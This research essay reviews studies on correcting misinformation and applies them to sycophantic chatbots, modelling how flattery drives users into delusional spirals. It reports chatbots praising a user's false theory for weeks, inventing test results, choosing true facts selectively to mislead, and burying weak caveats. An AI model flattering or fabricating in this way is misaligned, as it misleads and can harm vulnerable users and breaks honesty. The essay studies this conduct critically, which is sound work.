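As evidence for selective retrieval, Ecker and colleagues point out that the effect grows when the false claim is more familiar and when more time passes before the test. Brain-imaging studies, which they regard as preliminary, link continued reliance on a false claim to brain activity while people answer questions, not while they read the correction. These studies also suggest that people actively recollect the false claim, which fits poorly with the idea that it comes back through a vague sense of familiarity. The review also cites older participants as more susceptible, but some laboratory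 studies have found them no more susceptible than younger people, or less so.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest version of the retrieval account in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They showed Americans mock social media posts about fictional politicians. Some candidates were accused of misconduct in one post and cleared by facts in a second, while for others both posts were harmless. The main analyses of the two experiments included about 950 participants, each of whom rated candidates of both kinds.

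Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than the ones nobody had accused. The standardised effect was 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. It fell to about 0.27 within half an hour and was about the same two days later. To test whether people were simply forgetting the refutations, the researchers looked only at candidates whose posts a participant later recognised correctly. The gap was still there, at between 0.30 and 0.41. Many participants had no such candidates, so this analysis left them out, but forgetting alone does not easily explain the gap that remained.

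Ratings of a stranger are not quite beliefs, and earlier studies of accusations against people had mixed results. In some, a retraction completely undid the damage. Participants in this study may also have thought that a refuted accusation was still mildly incriminating. If so, their ratings reflected a conclusion drawn from both posts rather than a failure of memory.

A simpler possibility, which neither account really covers, is that some people understand a correction but don't believe it. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which leaving out people who had forgotten the retraction didn't change the effect, while people who said they didn't believe the retraction showed a much larger effect.

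Ecker and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary. Both can explain why a detailed refutation works better than a bare denial, since detail gives the person more to build into the new version and more to remember later. A bare denial of what caused a fire, for example, leaves the person with no cause for it. According to *How Stories in Memory Perpetuate the Continued Influence of False Information* (2020), people prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct one with a piece missing. The paper also reports that the effect is less likely for stories that end badly, presumably because people then try harder to work out what happened.

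### How large the effect is

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*. On average, false information still had a small influence after a correction. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 would mean that corrections had removed the influence entirely, and it was only just statistically significant (p = .045). The effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation, far smaller than in the fire experiments. The difference may be partly due to how influence was measured, since counting inferences can reveal an influence that a direct question about belief would miss.

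The average also hides some large differences. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well when that source had seemed credible, when people had encountered the claim several times before the correction, or when the correction was delayed. A chatbot that retracts its own claim has the advantage of being the source. But in a case like Allan Brooks's, it would also be retracting something it had repeated for weeks to a user who trusted it.

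Corrections may leave more than a small residue of false belief in real cases. Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018) pooled 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found a moderate correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the false claim less. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up for the experiment, but only 0.14 for misinformation already circulating in the real world. A theory that a user has held for weeks is presumably closer to the second kind, although it doesn't circulate.

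Researchers disagree more about whether corrections of scientific claims work. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on average. Critics replied in *Nature Human Behaviour* that corrections of scientific misinformation do work. Chan and Albarracin (2025), who worked on the meta-analysis, responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

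The same overview of biases mentions another meta-analysis, in which more detailed debunking was associated with more persistent false beliefs. This seems to contradict the advice to give details, but the meta-analysis compared separate studies, and researchers may write their most detailed rebuttals for the claims that are hardest to correct. The fire experiments assigned people to different corrections within the same study, so I'd give them more weight here, even though they were small.

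Whether an AI or a human wrote the false claim also seems to matter little. In the second experiment of *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, AI-written misinformation influenced people's reasoning about as much as human-written misinformation, and debunking reduced that influence. However, the participants were reading text and had not spent weeks talking with its author.

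The lasting improvement in the 2024 conspiracy trial is compatible with continued influence. After a correction, people can believe a false claim less than they did before, while the claim still affects their reasoning compared with that of people who never encountered it.

### Do corrections backfire?

A correction could in principle strengthen the false belief it was meant to correct, which is called a *backfire effect*. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such effects in 2010, after giving people realistic news articles that contained a false claim, with or without a correction. In their best-known example, conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion.

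The famous backfire effect, which would give a chatbot a reason not to correct people, has not held up as a general rule. In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on thousands of people and dozens of politically divisive issues, and found that beliefs generally moved towards the facts, as Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) call backfire effects "fairly rare". Ecker and colleagues see a growing consensus that even corrections that clash with a person's worldview usually do some good.

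A correction that feels like an attack on someone's identity can still, in rare cases, prompt them to discredit its source or look for evidence on their own side. In an exploratory study, Wise and colleagues had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but two framed them in terms of particular values. Some people resisted and reinforced their original positions, including a third of conservatives with the chatbot that favoured cuts and over half of liberals with the one that favoured increases. The chatbots were arguing for a policy preference, not correcting a factual error, so the study doesn't renew support for the 2010 finding. It does suggest that people may harden against the values that come with a message even when they don't dispute its facts.

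The fear that a correction will strengthen a user's false belief is therefore a weak reason for a chatbot not to contradict the user. If a correction disappoints, it is more likely because the belief weakens slightly but remains strong.

### Mistaken beliefs and delusions

All of this research concerns ordinary mistaken beliefs rather than clinical delusions. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. According to the manual, a delusion can be hard to tell from a strongly held idea, and the distinction depends partly on how firmly the person holds the belief despite clear evidence against it.

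None of the experiments above recruited people because they had delusions, so we can't infer from them how a correction would affect someone in a psychotic or manic episode. A better explanation helps a student who needs to know what caused a fire, but it may do nothing for a person who needs clinical care more than a better argument and whose certainty doesn't rest on the explanation.

The definition also limits what we can learn from the worst cases. If a user still believes something after many clear corrections, the corrections may have been poor, or the belief may have been one that no correction could change. People who end up in news reports or lawsuits are more likely than other users to hold beliefs of the second kind. Counting failed corrections in their transcripts would therefore underestimate how well corrections work for other users.

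Brooks, by contrast, gave up his belief soon after getting an outside opinion. This is some evidence against a fixed delusion and is consistent with his therapist's view. It doesn't rule out the manic episode that the psychiatrist Nina Vasan suspected, because such an episode might already have been easing.

### A theory that loses its central equation

Suppose a user has spent three weeks working with a chatbot on a theory that every living thing has a "resonance", *R*. The theory's central equation is *R = t + f*, where *t* is the time since birth and *f* is the frequency of the heartbeat. The chatbot then replies that the equation is meaningless because it adds a time to a frequency.

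The reply is right, and the user can check it. For a time of one minute and a frequency of five beats per second, the sum is 60 + 5 = 65 in seconds but 1 + 300 = 301 in minutes. The "resonance" depends on the choice of units, so it can't be a property of the animal.

This is a good correction of the equation. But the user believes in the theory, and the theory has been explaining a good deal more than the equation:

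| What the user has seen | How the theory explains it | A true explanation that the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reported that *R* matched data from 40 species | The theory is correct | The chatbot never ran the test and made up the result |
| The chatbot called the work a breakthrough for three weeks | It recognised an important discovery | Its training favours praise, and it was continuing a conversation already full of it |
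| Four biologists didn't answer the user's emails | The idea threatens their field | Scientists get many such emails and seldom have time to reply |
| The theory also seemed to fit sleep, music and ageing | It is universal | A quantity without a fixed meaning can seem to fit almost anything |

After the chatbot's reply, the user is in the position of a student who has just read that the closet was empty. The student still needs a cause for the explosions and has only the old one. The user can keep the false belief with a small change, perhaps by asking for a constant that makes the units agree. The user can also decide that the chatbot made a mistake that evening, which would explain one odd reply without casting doubt on three weeks of agreement.

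The two accounts predict somewhat different problems. If integration fails, the user accepts that the equation is wrong but never connects this with the 40 species or the unanswered emails, so the rest of the theory survives. If retrieval is the problem, the user may accept that evening that the whole theory is wrong, but when they read an article about heart rates a week later, the theory comes back to mind faster than the objection to it.

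A fuller reply would supply the missing explanations along with the correction. The chatbot would have to admit that it had invented the match with the data, say why its praise was worth so little, and give the ordinary reason for the biologists' silence. The fire experiments suggest that this should work better than the sentence about units alone, but that it wouldn't remove every trace of the theory. Nobody has tested such a reply on a person who has spent weeks building a theory with a chatbot.

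None of the experiments above had people help construct the false account, so they don't show whether a belief the user helped to write is harder to dislodge than one they read in a report. Some evidence suggests that it is. People who called their conspiracy theory very important changed their minds less in the 2024 trial, and a co-written theory probably has more connections to the rest of the user's life than a claim about a closet full of paint. But in the 1992 fire experiment, students who had more time to build on the false claim before its correction relied on it no more than the others did. Someone who built a theory may also know its parts well enough to see how much depends on a broken equation.

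## Does it matter how often a correction is made, and where it stands?

In the fire experiments, students read the false claim about paint and gas once, and then read once that the closet was empty. A chatbot can support a false belief far more often than it corrects it. ChatGPT reassured Allan Brooks more than 50 times, and when a chatbot does express doubt, it may do so in a single line at the end of an enthusiastic reply. Psychologists have tested how much repetition and position matter, though mostly with trivia, headlines and short stories.

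### Repeating the false claim

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977, in an experiment that Hassan and Barber (2021) describe in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. Participants judged a list of plausible statements in each of three sessions. Some were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some were false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Half of the statements in the second and third sessions were repeats. Participants rated the repeats as truer each time, whether they were true or false.

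The most common explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that they are easier to process. In everyday life, statements that are easy to process are often true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They don't notice when a statement is easy to process only because they have read it before.

Knowing that a statement is false doesn't reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants already knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for a contested topic. Hassan and Barber also cite studies in which the effect appeared even when researchers had told participants that the source was unreliable,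 or when the statement had first come with a qualifier that cast doubt on it. Chatbots often hedge a claim while repeating it, and the finding about qualifiers is a reason to doubt that hedging does much to prevent the effect.

Repetition has a real but modest effect on how true a statement seems. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After adjusting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. Results varied a lot between studies, partly because of what happened when people first encountered the statement. In earlier experiments they cite, people were less susceptible if they had to judge a statement's accuracy when they first encountered it. In another study they cite, labelling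 a false claim as "disputed" had little impact, whereas labelling it "false" eliminated the effect.

Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, so they are a poor model of three weeks with a chatbot. Hassan and Barber ran two experiments with more repetitions, up to 27 in the second. In the first, 51 people saw trivia statements one, three, five, seven or nine times and rated how interesting they were. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The repeated statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76.

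In both experiments, ratings kept rising with repetition, but by less and less. The curve was roughly logarithmic. Hassan and Barber compared the ratings with the logarithm of one plus the number of earlier showings. If that relationship were exact, the first showing would add as much as the next two combined, or the four after those. Someone who had seen a claim 50 times would need to see it another 51 times to gain as much as the first showing added. Nobody has tested numbers that high, but the curve suggests that mere repetition has most of its effect early. The fiftieth reassurance probably added little to Brooks's belief through familiarity alone.

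A chatbot rarely repeats itself word for word, but Udry and Barber, whose work Ye and colleagues discuss, argue that only the meaning has to stay the same. Two statements that mention the same things but relate them inconsistently shouldn't produce the effect of repetition. If they are right, ten differently worded passages praising a theory count as repetitions of it, but a sentence that mentions the theory to deny it does not.

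Repetition can also make people resist a claim. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who placed a claim about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The repetition seemed to make the claim more believable, but readers also saw it as an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief. A user might likewise resist a chatbot that keeps telling them their discovery is worthless, but they have little reason to resist praise they welcome.

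None of this is enough to explain a delusional spiral. Moving from 3.76 to 4.49 on a six-point scale is a small shift towards "true", and it comes from trivia that participants had no reason to care about. ChatGPT also gave Brooks arguments, made-up test results and explanations for the experts' silence, all of which could persuade someone who had never heard the claim before.

### Repeating the correction

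If repetition strengthens a false claim, it might strengthen a correction too. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Correcting false information in memory*, again using the warehouse fire. Participants read once or three times that the closet held volatile materials. They then read either no retraction or one or three retractions saying that it had been empty. That made six groups, and a seventh group never read the false claim. After ten minutes on another task, participants answered questions about the fire, and the researchers counted references to the false claim in their answers.

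The economist Berk Özler summarises the results in the World Bank's *Misinformation and its consequences*. People referred to the false claim more often if they had read it three times than if they had read it once. Three retractions worked substantially better than one for people who had read the claim three times, but no better for those who had read it only once. No number of retractions brought the references down to the level of the group that had never read the claim, even though participants remembered the retractions.

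Repeating a correction helps when the false claim has also been repeated, but the claim still has some influence. Ecker and colleagues simulated this by assuming that people draw at random on what they have stored in memory. In their simulation, retractions have much effect only if they are about as numerous as the false statements.

More recent evidence also suggests that a second correction may add little. Arreola's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Will Spacing Retractions Modulate the Continued Influence Effect?*, reports two experiments with a news story. Two retractions did no better than one in the first experiment, while three did better than one in the second. Spreading the retractions through the story had no advantage over putting them together. All the retractions appeared within one story, so the thesis doesn't show whether a reminder on another day would help.

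People also need to pay attention to a correction for it to work. In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues had some participants memorise a seven-digit number while they read the false claim, the retraction or both. Among people who had read the false claim with full attention, the retraction worked if they could concentrate on it, but had no significant effect if they were holding a number in mind as they read it. Someone who is absorbed in a theory is likely to give the chatbot's exciting messages full attention. If they skim the one that disagrees, they are somewhat like the participants who read the retraction while remembering a number.

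These retractions gave people no other cause for the fire. In Johnson and Seifert's work, signs of arson did far more to correct the false belief than a bare correction did. A chatbot that has already written "this isn't real" would therefore probably do better to explain what the user has seen than to write the same sentence twice more. No experiment described here has compared the two directly.

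### Before, during or after the claim

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested whether the position of very short corrections matters. In two experiments, a total of 2,683 people each read 36 social media headlines, half true and half false, and rated their accuracy. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

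| When the tag appeared | Change in misjudged headlines after a week, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

Overall, tags shown after the headline clearly worked best. Brashier and colleagues think these tags acted as feedback. Someone who rates a headline as accurate and then sees "false" is surprised, and people remember surprising feedback well. Someone who sees "false" first may pay little attention to the headline and remember nothing useful about it.

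However, much of the advantage came from the true headlines. For the false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Only tags shown beforehand clearly did worse. For a chatbot correcting a false belief, the safest reading is that a one-word verdict works better with or after the claim than before it.

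"After" meant a few seconds later, so this result is no reason for a chatbot to wait a week before contradicting a user's theory. In Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, delayed corrections worked less well, although a delay of a few messages within Johnson and Seifert's fire story made little difference.

A late correction has one possible advantage, since people may give extra weight to whatever they read last. Whether they do seems to depend partly on when they have to make up their minds. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of how people form impressions of others. Participants who gave one rating at the end relied more on early information, while those who gave a new rating after every item relied more on recent information.

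This could have explained a puzzling result in the team's own work. In four earlier experiments, people repeatedly rated a fictitious man as they learned about him, and a retracted accusation had no detectable effect on their ratings. Perhaps the repeated ratings had drawn attention to the retraction. So Mickelberg and colleagues ran three new experiments, each with about 300 Americans, in which participants read 27 statements about "John" and judged him only at the end. The thirteenth statement was an accusation, and the nineteenth retracted it.

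After the retraction, the accusation that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife had no clear effect on the ratings, and neither did the accusation that he had cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree. But the accusation that he had kicked his dog in the head still had a small effect. All three experiments collected ratings in the same way, so the collection method can't fully explain the difference. The true effect may be so small that samples of this size detect it only sometimes.

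A chatbot user who responds to every message is arguably more like the people who gave repeated ratings. If recent information counts for more in that situation, a correction would have this advantage only until the next message, which is likely to be another affirmation in a conversation full of praise.

### The order within a message

Fact-checkers have long disagreed about how to arrange a correction. They can state the myth, label it false and then explain the facts. They can give the facts first, so that people read the myth with those facts in mind. Or they can leave the myth out, for fear that repeating it will make it more familiar and so more believable, as the illusory truth effect might suggest.

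Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared these formats in four experiments:

- The first gave 588 Americans a misleading article about climate change and then a correction. The format made no difference to their general views. Those who read the facts first did give a better estimate of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming (89%, compared with 77% for myth-first; the correction gave 97%), but this was a single question.
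- The second compared myth-first and fact-first versions of video lectures in an online course. The 1,002 students who completed both surveys learned equally well from either, though most had accurate views to begin with.
- In the third, 99 people read short corrections of myths on topics such as alcohol and the brain. Every format lowered belief, and none was significantly better than the standard myth-first one.
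- The fourth used the same myths with 197 students and tested them one or three weeks later. Here myth-first was somewhat better than fact-first.

The advantage in the fourth experiment was small, and whether a myth was corrected at all mattered far more than the format of the correction. Differences between formats accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief, compared with 28% when the comparison included uncorrected myths.

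Leaving out the myth brought no benefit either, and no format backfired. An earlier study, *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, had given some reason to prefer facts alone, because belief change lasted better over a week when people read a confirmed fact than when they read a retracted myth. But it found no backfire from repeating myths. Restating the false claim in full may even help when it is fresh in the person's mind. *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* reports that complete reminders improved corrections of claims people had seen twice and fairly recently, while partial reminders worked better for claims they had seen once and longer ago. A user in the middle of a delusional spiral is in the first situation, so a chatbot need not avoid naming the theory it is rejecting.

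Some advisers recommend a "truth sandwich", which puts the myth between two statements of the truth. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not test this, but their results give no reason to expect the arrangement itself to help much. Stating the truth twice might still help a little against a claim the person has come across many times.

Corrections may also have a side effect. In the fourth experiment, students who had read only corrected myths about a topic became more sceptical of true statements about it than students who had read nothing. Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that the test itself may have caused this by putting the myths and the related facts side by side. If the effect also occurs outside the test, a chatbot that rejects a user's theory should confirm the parts that are right.

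### A caveat in the last line

None of these experiments tested a caveat inside a chatbot's reply, so applying their results to one is extrapolation. Suppose a chatbot is replying to the user discussed earlier, whose theory rests on the equation *R = t + f*, which adds a time to a frequency. The chatbot opens by calling the theory elegant and spends four paragraphs applying it to sleep and music. Near the end it adds, "The units may need some attention," and then offers to draft the next chapter.

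The caveat comes at the end of the reply, which is a good place for a correction. In the myth-first format the explanation comes last, and Brashier and colleagues' tags worked best after the headline. Moving the caveat to the top would make it harder to miss, but the user would then read four paragraphs that treat the theory as sound.

A bigger problem is that the sentence isn't a correction. "May need some attention" is compatible with the theory being true, and a keen user will read it as something to fix later. It is closer to the "disputed" label, which did little, than to the "false" label, which worked. The corrections that Swire-Thompson and colleagues rearranged all had the same basic parts, including a clear verdict and an explanation, which ran to about 65 words in the later experiments. Their finding that order hardly matters applies to corrections with these parts, not to a caveat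 that has neither.

The caveat is also easy to overlook. Swire-Thompson and colleagues advise against describing a misconception without a prominent correction next to it, for example in a news headline. Here the praise comes first, as a headline does, and the caveat comes later. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read the text, and "MYTH" in capitals is hard to miss, but a user who has asked whether the theory works gets an answer in the first line and may only skim the rest.

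The reply then ends with an offer to draft another chapter. This makes sense only if there is a theory to write about, so the offer implies that the user can ignore the caveat. It is also easy to accept. If the user types "yes, please", the chatbot writes the chapter, and the conversation continues as if the problem with the units had never come up. Something close to this reportedly happened when Gemini reminded Jonathan Gavalas that they were role-playing and then went back to the role.

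A better reply could still end with the correction. It might acknowledge that the user was right to look for patterns in heart rates, then explain that the equation is false because its result changes with the choice of units, so the match with sleep and music means nothing. It could also offer to show the calculation in seconds and then in minutes. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that putting the explanation first would work just as well. The reply should leave out the four paragraphs about sleep and music and the offer of another chapter.

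## How many affirmations does one correction have to outweigh?

In Ecker and colleagues' simulation, the number of retractions had to roughly match the number of false statements, but the simulation didn't account for what the listener thinks of the speaker. Praise is weak evidence when it comes from someone who praises everything, and criticism from that person is stronger evidence. The number of affirmations a correction should cancel therefore depends on what the user believes about the chatbot, and a mathematical model from February 2026 makes it possible to quantify this.

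### The model

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, imagine a user who is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user discusses it with a chatbot for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
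2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the wrong one.
3. The bot chooses what to report. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
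4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

A user who drifts towards the wrong answer voices it more often and so gets more support for it, even though the bot does not aim to convince the user of either answer.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In this model, a fact that supports a claim has a probability of 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5.

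### A user who trusts every reply

The first user in the paper assumes the bot is always impartial. Chandra and colleagues report simulations, not the effect of single messages, so the arithmetic in this section uses their parameters but does not come from the paper.

Suppose this user starts at 50% on a false claim. The first affirmation raises their belief to 60%, the second to 69% and the third to 77%. After 12 affirmations, the odds are about 130 to 1, which is a belief of 99.2%. One correction then lowers the odds to 86 to 1 and the belief to 98.9%.

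That correction carried exactly as much weight as any of the affirmations. It moved the user by less than half a point, compared with ten points for the first affirmation, only because the user was already so sure by then. A researcher who asked for a rating from 0 to 100 would see almost no change and might conclude that the user had ignored the correction.

The correction also does little to change what happens next. The user is still 98.9% confident in the false claim and will almost certainly voice it again. If π is 0.6, the bot will affirm the claim 76% of the time, because it flatters in 60% of rounds and happens to pick a misleading fact in 40% of the others. One more affirmation returns the user's confidence to 99.2%.

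### A user who knows the bot flatters

Now suppose the user knows that π is 0.6 and that the bot may invent facts. A π of 0.6 is realistic, since Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on measurements published in 2025.

This user's claim is likely to be affirmed whether it is true or false. The probability of an affirmation is 0.84 if the claim is true (the 60% of rounds with flattery, plus three-fifths of the remaining 40%) and 0.76 if it is false. An affirmation therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.84/0.76, or about 1.1.

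A correction can come only from an impartial round. Its probability is 0.24 if the claim is false and 0.16 if it is true, so it still changes the odds by the full factor of 1.5. Four affirmations, each changing the odds by a factor of 1.1, together change them by a factor of roughly 1.5 in the other direction, so one correction cancels about four affirmations.

The same calculation works for other values of π, and for a bot that flatters but states only true facts:

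| Share of rounds in which the bot flatters | Inventing bot: weight of an affirmation | Inventing bot: weight of a correction | Affirmations one correction cancels | Truthful bot: weight of an affirmation | Truthful bot: weight of a correction | Affirmations one correction cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.2 |
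| 60% | 1.11 | 1.50 | 4.1 | 1.37 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 1.50 | 9.1 | 1.34 | 1.96 | 2.3 |

This difference in weights can reverse the outcome of a conversation. If a user voices the same false claim to the inventing bot for 100 rounds, with π at 0.6, the user gets on average 76 affirmations and 24 corrections. The trusting user counts a surplus of 52 affirmations and becomes practically certain of the claim. The user who knows about the flattery reads the same messages and ends up less convinced than at the start, because the 76 affirmations multiply the odds of the claim by about 2,000, but the 24 corrections divide them by about 17,000.

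### What the simulations found

The informed user in the paper has a harder task because they don't know the value of π. They start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and have to work out from the replies both how sycophantic the bot is and which answer is right.

Chandra and colleagues tested each kind of user with each kind of bot. They raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each value. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the wrong answer.

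| | Bot that may invent facts | Bot that states only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting user** | Spirals become more common as π rises, and reach half of all conversations when π is 1 | Spirals are less common, but still increase with π |
| **Informed user** | Spirals are much rarer. They exceed the impartial bot's rate when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, and decline from 0.6 upwards | Spirals are rarer than for the trusting user, but increase with π and exceed the impartial bot's rate from 0.2 upwards |

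With a trusting user, both bots caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one even when π was only 0.1. The figure is one half when the bot always flatters because it confirms whatever the user says first, and a user who starts at 50% is as likely to say the wrong thing as the right one.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. Trusting users spiralled less often with this bot than with the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero, because a shift in a user's opinion didn't make the random bot more likely to produce claims supporting that opinion.

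An informed user, who applies Bayes' rule with a correct picture of how the bot works, can only rarely become confident of a falsehood. If they start from even odds, the chance that they reach 99% confidence in the wrong answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π they consider possible. This bound follows from Ville's inequality and holds however long the conversation lasts. The "ideal Bayesians" who spiral in large numbers are the trusting users, who apply Bayes' rule correctly but start from a false assumption about the bot.

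A rerun of the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) fits this. It simulated 50 rounds of conversation with a bot that makes things up. When π was 0.8, 44.5% of trusting users reached 99% confidence in the wrong answer, but fewer than 0.2% of informed users did so at any value of π tested. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a rate of 0.1% would mean a million people among a billion users.

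### Misleading someone with true facts

A bot that says nothing false can still mislead by choosing what to mention. In the paper's example, the day's news includes a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has voiced doubts about the flu shot, the sycophantic bot chooses to mention the allergic reaction.

If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 2/5 chance of suggesting danger. A bot that always flatters needs only one of its two facts to do so, which lets it support a worried user in 64 rounds out of 100, while an impartial bot would do so in 40. The trusting user treats each fact as a random sample of the evidence, and so sees a majority for the wrong answer. With five facts to choose from, the bot could support the user in 92 rounds out of 100, and real chatbots have far more than five.

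In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found something similar in an experiment with people. They asked 557 participants to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess and how sure they were of it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them more examples. A participant who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. In the groups where the researchers controlled the choice of examples, every example fit the true rule.

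When the examples came from a fixed random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to GPT-5.1 without special instructions. Confidence rose by 5.4 points in the GPT-5.1 group and fell by 56.8 points in the random group, though that drop is less certain because more people in the random group left without giving a final rating. Another group saw examples chosen to contradict their guesses, and their confidence fell by 20.6 points. People responded to contrary evidence, at least on a puzzle they had no personal stake in.

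Those participants didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples, so a better match for the informed user is Enke (2020), *What You See Is All There Is*, in which people knew how their information was selected. They estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the numbers on the side they had guessed, but only some or none of the others.

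Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and is shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate for all six is 110. Participants were paid for accuracy and had to pass a test on how the computer chose the numbers, but many still averaged only the numbers they could see. A reminder to think about the missing numbers cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that participants hadn't thought of them.

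Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters may likewise not ask which facts it has left out. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations with human and AI persuaders and found that only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones. Those persuaders were free to lie, so we can't infer from this figure what a chatbot restricted to true statements would do.

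### Why moderate sycophancy is hard to detect

An informed user can detect flattery only by noticing that the bot agrees too often. If a user voices the right and wrong answers equally often, an impartial bot agrees with them in 50% of rounds, while an inventing bot that always flatters agrees in 100%. The user of the flattering bot soon notices this and discounts everything it says. Their belief stays near 50%, so they learn nothing but avoid the delusion. This is why spirals decline when π is high.

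An inventing bot that flatters half the time agrees in 75% of rounds, or about 15 out of 20. That is harder to interpret, because an impartial bot would agree in about 12 rounds out of 20 with a user who was right every time. The flattering bot also gives some honest replies, so the user has a reason to keep listening.

The truthful bot's flattery is never as conspicuous as the inventing bot's, because the truthful bot sometimes has no suitable fact and has to disagree. Even when it flatters at every opportunity, it agrees with this user in 74% of rounds, about as often as the inventing bot does when it flatters half the time. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why the truthful bot misled informed users more often than the inventing one did. Stopping a chatbot from making things up without reducing its tendency to flatter could therefore make the flattery harder to notice. For trusting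 users, who don't look for flattery, the truthful bot was still much safer.

### When a flatterer disagrees

A rational user who suspects flattery should give the chatbot's disagreement more weight than its agreement. With the inventing bot, a correction keeps its full weight while affirmations lose theirs. With the truthful bot, a correction gains weight. If that bot always flatters, it contradicts the user only when both of its facts do, so a correction counts as two facts and changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

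Political scientists have made a similar point. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert, in which a leader can learn something from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation that they couldn't learn from a neutral adviser's. If a general who almost always favours war advises against one, the plan must look very bad.

Newspaper readers seem to reason this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that a newspaper's endorsement of a Democratic presidential candidate had less influence if the paper leaned left than if it was neutral or leaned right, and that the reverse held for Republicans. According to a summary from Brown University (2011), The New York Times' predictable endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 won over fewer than 1% of its readers. Two newspapers' surprise endorsements had the largest effects.

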